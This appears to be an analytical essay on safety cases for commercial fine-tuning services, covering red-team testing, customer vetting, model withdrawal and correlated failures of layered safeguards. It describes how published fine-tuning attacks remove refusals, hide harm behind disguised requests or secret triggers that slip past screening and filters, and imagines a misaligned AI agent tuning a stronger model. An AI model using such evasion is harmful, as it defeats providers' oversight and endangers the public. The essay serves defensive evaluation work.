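Real attackers may put in more effort than any paid red team. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's approach, proposes compensating for this by giving the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or looser safeguards during the test. It also recommends that the red team work separately from the people who build the safeguards, so that the two groups are less likely to overlook the same things.

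Testing against a loosened filter gives a useful margin for attacks that the filter can partly detect. If a team needs 100 hours to get past a filter set to block only the most obvious cases, it would need at least as long against the normal setting. An attack that the filter can't detect at all takes the same time at any setting, so the test gives no margin against the attacks that worry a provider most.

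Murphy and colleagues describe an imbalance that favours the attacker, who needs only one method that works, while the provider has to block every method. The history of published attacks supports this. In Murphy and colleagues' own attacks, fine-tuning a closed model cost $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours.

A provider can answer that one successful attack doesn't disprove its claim, which is only that misuse through the service takes so much time that it adds little risk. This is a fair answer while each attacker has to invent a method. It gets much weaker after somebody publishes one, because the next attacker has to pay only for the fine-tuning job. A provider should therefore report how many hours its red team needs when it starts from nothing and when it starts with every published method, and use the lower figure.

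### Access

A provider can support this claim by having the team that tests its account bans try to pass vetting under false pretences. OpenAI lists a similar test, which measures how many accounts a red team can create undetected. The provider also needs evidence about vetted customers' purposes, which it can get, for example, by checking a sample of their tuned models against what they said they would build.

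The weakness of vetting is that a single failure may be enough. If ten malicious people apply in a year and vetting stops each of them with 90% probability, there is a 65% chance that at least one gets in. That person can then share the tuned model with others. Some malicious customers will have a real company, a clean record and a believable project. Murphy and colleagues raise the possibility of non-human attackers in the future, such as a misaligned AI agent that tunes a more powerful model. If the agent worked from an honest customer's account, checking the customer's identity wouldn't help.

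Vetting still has an advantage over the technical checks because a customer can't defeat it by changing the training data. It also makes customers traceable, so someone who has shown a passport and a company registration risks more by misusing a tuned model than someone with a disposable email address. OpenAI words its trust-based claim strictly, as a claim that the people who gain access will not use the model in a way that poses the risk in question. A provider could plausibly defend that for a dozen partners whose projects its staff know well, but not for thousands of customers who signed up with a credit card.

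### Withdrawal

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, argues that misuse of models offered through a company's servers seems relatively low-stakes, because the company can withdraw a model that people clearly misuse, and small-scale misuse will probably happen and come to light before large-scale misuse.

A provider could test this directly by having staff act as attackers and run malicious tuned models, then timing how long the monitoring team takes to find the models and shut them down. Clymer and colleagues recommend practising such responses before release. OpenAI moved the other way in 2025, at least in name, when it gave safety drills a lower priority in favour of continuous red-teaming. Red-teaming can show that a safeguard fails but doesn't necessarily show how fast the staff react.

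The argument for withdrawing access assumes that misuse becomes visible while it is still small. That is reasonable for fraud or spam, because victims can complain. But someone working on a biological weapon harms nobody until the weapon is used, so the provider may have only the conversations as evidence, and some customers have approval to keep those out of its logs.

The developer may also respond too late. In Clymer and colleagues' example, experts judge that a novice can't use more than three answers a day, so 100 requests would take 34 days. If the developer identified the misuse after a week and then took the full month the example allows for a response, the person would already have finished asking. But that month was an arbitrary figure for changing the safeguards on a whole assistant, and withdrawing one tuned model ought to take hours.

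A customer who loses access keeps any saved answers but can't get more help when an experiment fails and those answers don't explain why. For novices, the people in Clymer and colleagues' model, that later help may be most of the benefit. An attacker who needed only a working piece of malicious code, and had already saved it, would lose nothing.

### When one method defeats several checks

A provider with several imperfect checks might estimate their combined failure rate by multiplying the individual rates. If data screening, a post-tuning audit and a filter each miss 20% of malicious customers, and their misses are unrelated, only 0.8% of those customers get past all three.

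Now suppose that 10% of malicious customers use a method that none of the checks can detect. For each check's overall miss rate to stay at 20%, it must miss about 11% of the other malicious customers. The share who get past all three checks is then 10.1%, roughly 13 times as high as before, although each check's miss rate is unchanged. A fourth check that also can't detect the method would barely reduce that share, because nearly everyone in it uses the method.

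The published attacks suggest that such blind spots exist. Halawi and colleagues' attack disguised the harm so that neither the data screening nor a standard test of plainly worded requests caught it, and a filter that reads only text might also miss the disguised conversations. The provider would then see nothing suspicious while the model was in use and would have no reason to withdraw it, so both the safeguard claim and the withdrawal claim would fail.

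Hiding the harmful behaviour doesn't necessarily weaken it. In Murphy and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o, tying it to a harmless-looking cue raised the harm score from about 0.35 to 0.7 or more. The effect was inconsistent in the smaller open models they tried.

| Shared cause | What can fail together |
|---|---|
| Disguised requests and answers | Data screening, standard post-tuning tests, text filters, and the monitoring that would lead to withdrawal |
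| A secret trigger | Post-tuning tests, and monitoring until the customer uses the trigger |
| A stolen or borrowed identity | Vetting, bans and tracing |
| An approved exemption from logging | Human review, investigation and the search for similar customers |
| A capability test that scored too low | The inability claim, and every safeguard the provider left out because of it |

The inability claim in the last row affects the others, even though disguising a request doesn't change what a model knows. A provider that believes a model is harmless will guard it less. OpenAI, for example, describes its newer checks for dangerous information as measures for its newer models. If a provider has misjudged an older model, that model will have few safeguards.

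Egler and colleagues' results are also consistent with this, since all eight of the attacks they reproduced got past OpenAI's existing checks. If data screening and the post-tuning test had each caught half of all attacks independently, the chance of all eight getting through would have been about one in 65,000. But the researchers took their attacks from published papers, which mostly describe methods that work, so we can't tell from this result how often the two checks fail together against ordinary malicious customers.

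OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection for its own models, which "reduce dependence on any single safeguard". OpenAI drew part of that lesson from the Hugging Face incident, after which it decided not to rely on isolated computing environments alone. Layers reduce this dependence to the extent that they fail for different reasons. A fine-tuning provider would gain more by combining a text check, a check on the model's internal activity, a limit on training and an identity check than by adding another text classifier. It should also avoid building the filter, the auditor and the test grader from the same model, since they might share its mistakes.

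To measure the overlap, a provider should let every malicious job in a red-team exercise run to the end and record which checks caught it. Ordinary records aren't enough because a job that data screening rejects never reaches the later checks, so nobody learns whether they would have caught it. The safety case should use the share of red-team jobs that got past all the checks instead of a product of separate rates.

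### Arguing from total failure

Murphy and colleagues avoid the problem of overlapping failures by assuming that every safeguard will fail, an outcome they call "likely". They want companies to test the dangerous capabilities of any tunable model extensively before release, and then to make an inability argument, a formal case that the model could not be used for severe harm even without working safeguards.

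Google DeepMind allows two kinds of safety case. Shah and colleagues use an inability case when tests show that a model lacks the capability to cause harm, and they then don't require safeguards against severe misuse. For a model with dangerous capabilities they use a red-teamed case, a safeguard argument in which stress tests show how hard the capability is to reach. They concede that red teams can measure this difficulty but that more research is needed to relate it to overall risk. Clymer and colleagues' uplift model tries to relate the two.

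The two positions agree about weak models. For a model that could cause severe harm, Murphy and colleagues' rule effectively bans selling fine-tuning until somebody invents safeguards that survive fine-tuning. A developer that followed Shah and colleagues could sell fine-tuning for the same model if its red team, working with the same access as a customer, found the dangerous capability hard enough to reach.

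Murphy and colleagues have the stronger argument about services that are open to anyone. Their attacks removed the refusals of every tunable model they tested thoroughly, including the OpenAI and Anthropic models that data screening was supposed to protect, and the customer needed no special status. Their evidence doesn't cover "every safeguard", because they didn't test identity checks or how quickly a provider finds and withdraws a harmful model. A provider that gives access only to a few vetted partners, runs filters and has staff monitor use might be able to make a safeguard argument even for a dangerous model, but nobody has published a test of that arrangement.

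Total failure is also a clearer standard to check. A reviewer of an inability argument judges one body of evidence about one model, and that evidence doesn't change when somebody finds a new way past the data filter, whereas a safeguard argument for a fine-tuning service has to be revised with every new attack. But the stricter standard prevents honest customers from tuning the strongest models, and it doesn't remove the doubt about capability tests.

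### Fine-tuning in developers' frameworks

The *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI last updated in April 2025, deals with fine-tuning in four places:

- Capability tests should match the access that attackers are likely to have. OpenAI's example is to fine-tune the model during testing if it plans to release the weights.
- Enabling fine-tuning on an existing model can bring the model back under review, if the change means that the earlier report on its capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applies.
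- A model that OpenAI fine-tunes from one it has judged to be below High will ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to expect a significant increase in capability.
- Fine-tuning access is one of the conditions that OpenAI may vary according to how far it trusts a customer.

Read strictly, these rules should make it hard to sell fine-tuning for a High model. The safeguards report for such a model would rely partly on refusals, which customers could remove, so OpenAI would have to write a new report. The rules require very little for a model below High. OpenAI is then relying on an inability argument, but doesn't state how far below the threshold a model must be before customers can train it. It's also unclear whether the exemption for models "we" fine-tune covers a customer's job, in which OpenAI runs the training but the customer chooses the data.

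Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework because it no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models, according to Fortune. The text supports his criticism. In an earlier beta version, OpenAI said fine-tuning might better bring out a model's capabilities. The current version still allows such tests but mentions them only for models whose weights OpenAI will release. Fine-tuning customers have more access than people who can only prompt a model, but less than people who have its weights. The framework leaves their case to the judgement of OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group.

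*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the framework's sections on safeguards generally don't state a level of assurance, which makes it less of a commitment. OpenAI asks that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, whereas the developer in Clymer and colleagues' argument has to name a number. A fine-tuning service would need such a number to judge whether a detection rate of 56.2%, or 90%, is good enough.

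OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May, three weeks after it stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers. The document covers the company's duties under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and serves as the public summary of its safety framework under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The sections on assessing and reducing risk don't mention customer fine-tuning. In them, however, OpenAI commits to considering a model's release and distribution strategy, and to documenting the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for releasing the model might no longer hold. Letting customers train the model on their own data is an obvious example.

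The legal framework also sets a far lower bar for harm than the *Preparedness Framework*'s definition of severe harm. It covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A sabotaged coding assistant that left the same security hole in many companies' software could plausibly do $1 billion of damage, so a provider that argued only about mass-casualty weapons would leave out this harm.

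Other developers' and governments' methods can cover fine-tuning if the people using them choose to include it. OpenAI compares its reports on capabilities and safeguards with those in Anthropic's policy. Shah and colleagues would restrict dangerous models to vetted groups of users and vetted uses, which could include fine-tuning. Clymer and colleagues follow AISI's five-step principles for evaluating safeguards: describe the attacker and the harm, describe the safeguards, plan the evaluation, run it, and turn the evidence into a safety case. For a fine-tuning service, the attacker described in the first step has to be a paying customer who can train the model. If the provider describes someone who can only type questions, every later step will address the wrong threat.

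OpenAI has started to use safety cases, but for the risks of training its own frontier models. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls such cases an "aspirational north star". eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also preparing a new version of the *Preparedness Framework*, alongside tighter isolation and permissions in its research systems. The new version could resolve Adler's complaint by requiring OpenAI to fine-tune a model during capability testing whenever customers will be able to fine-tune it.
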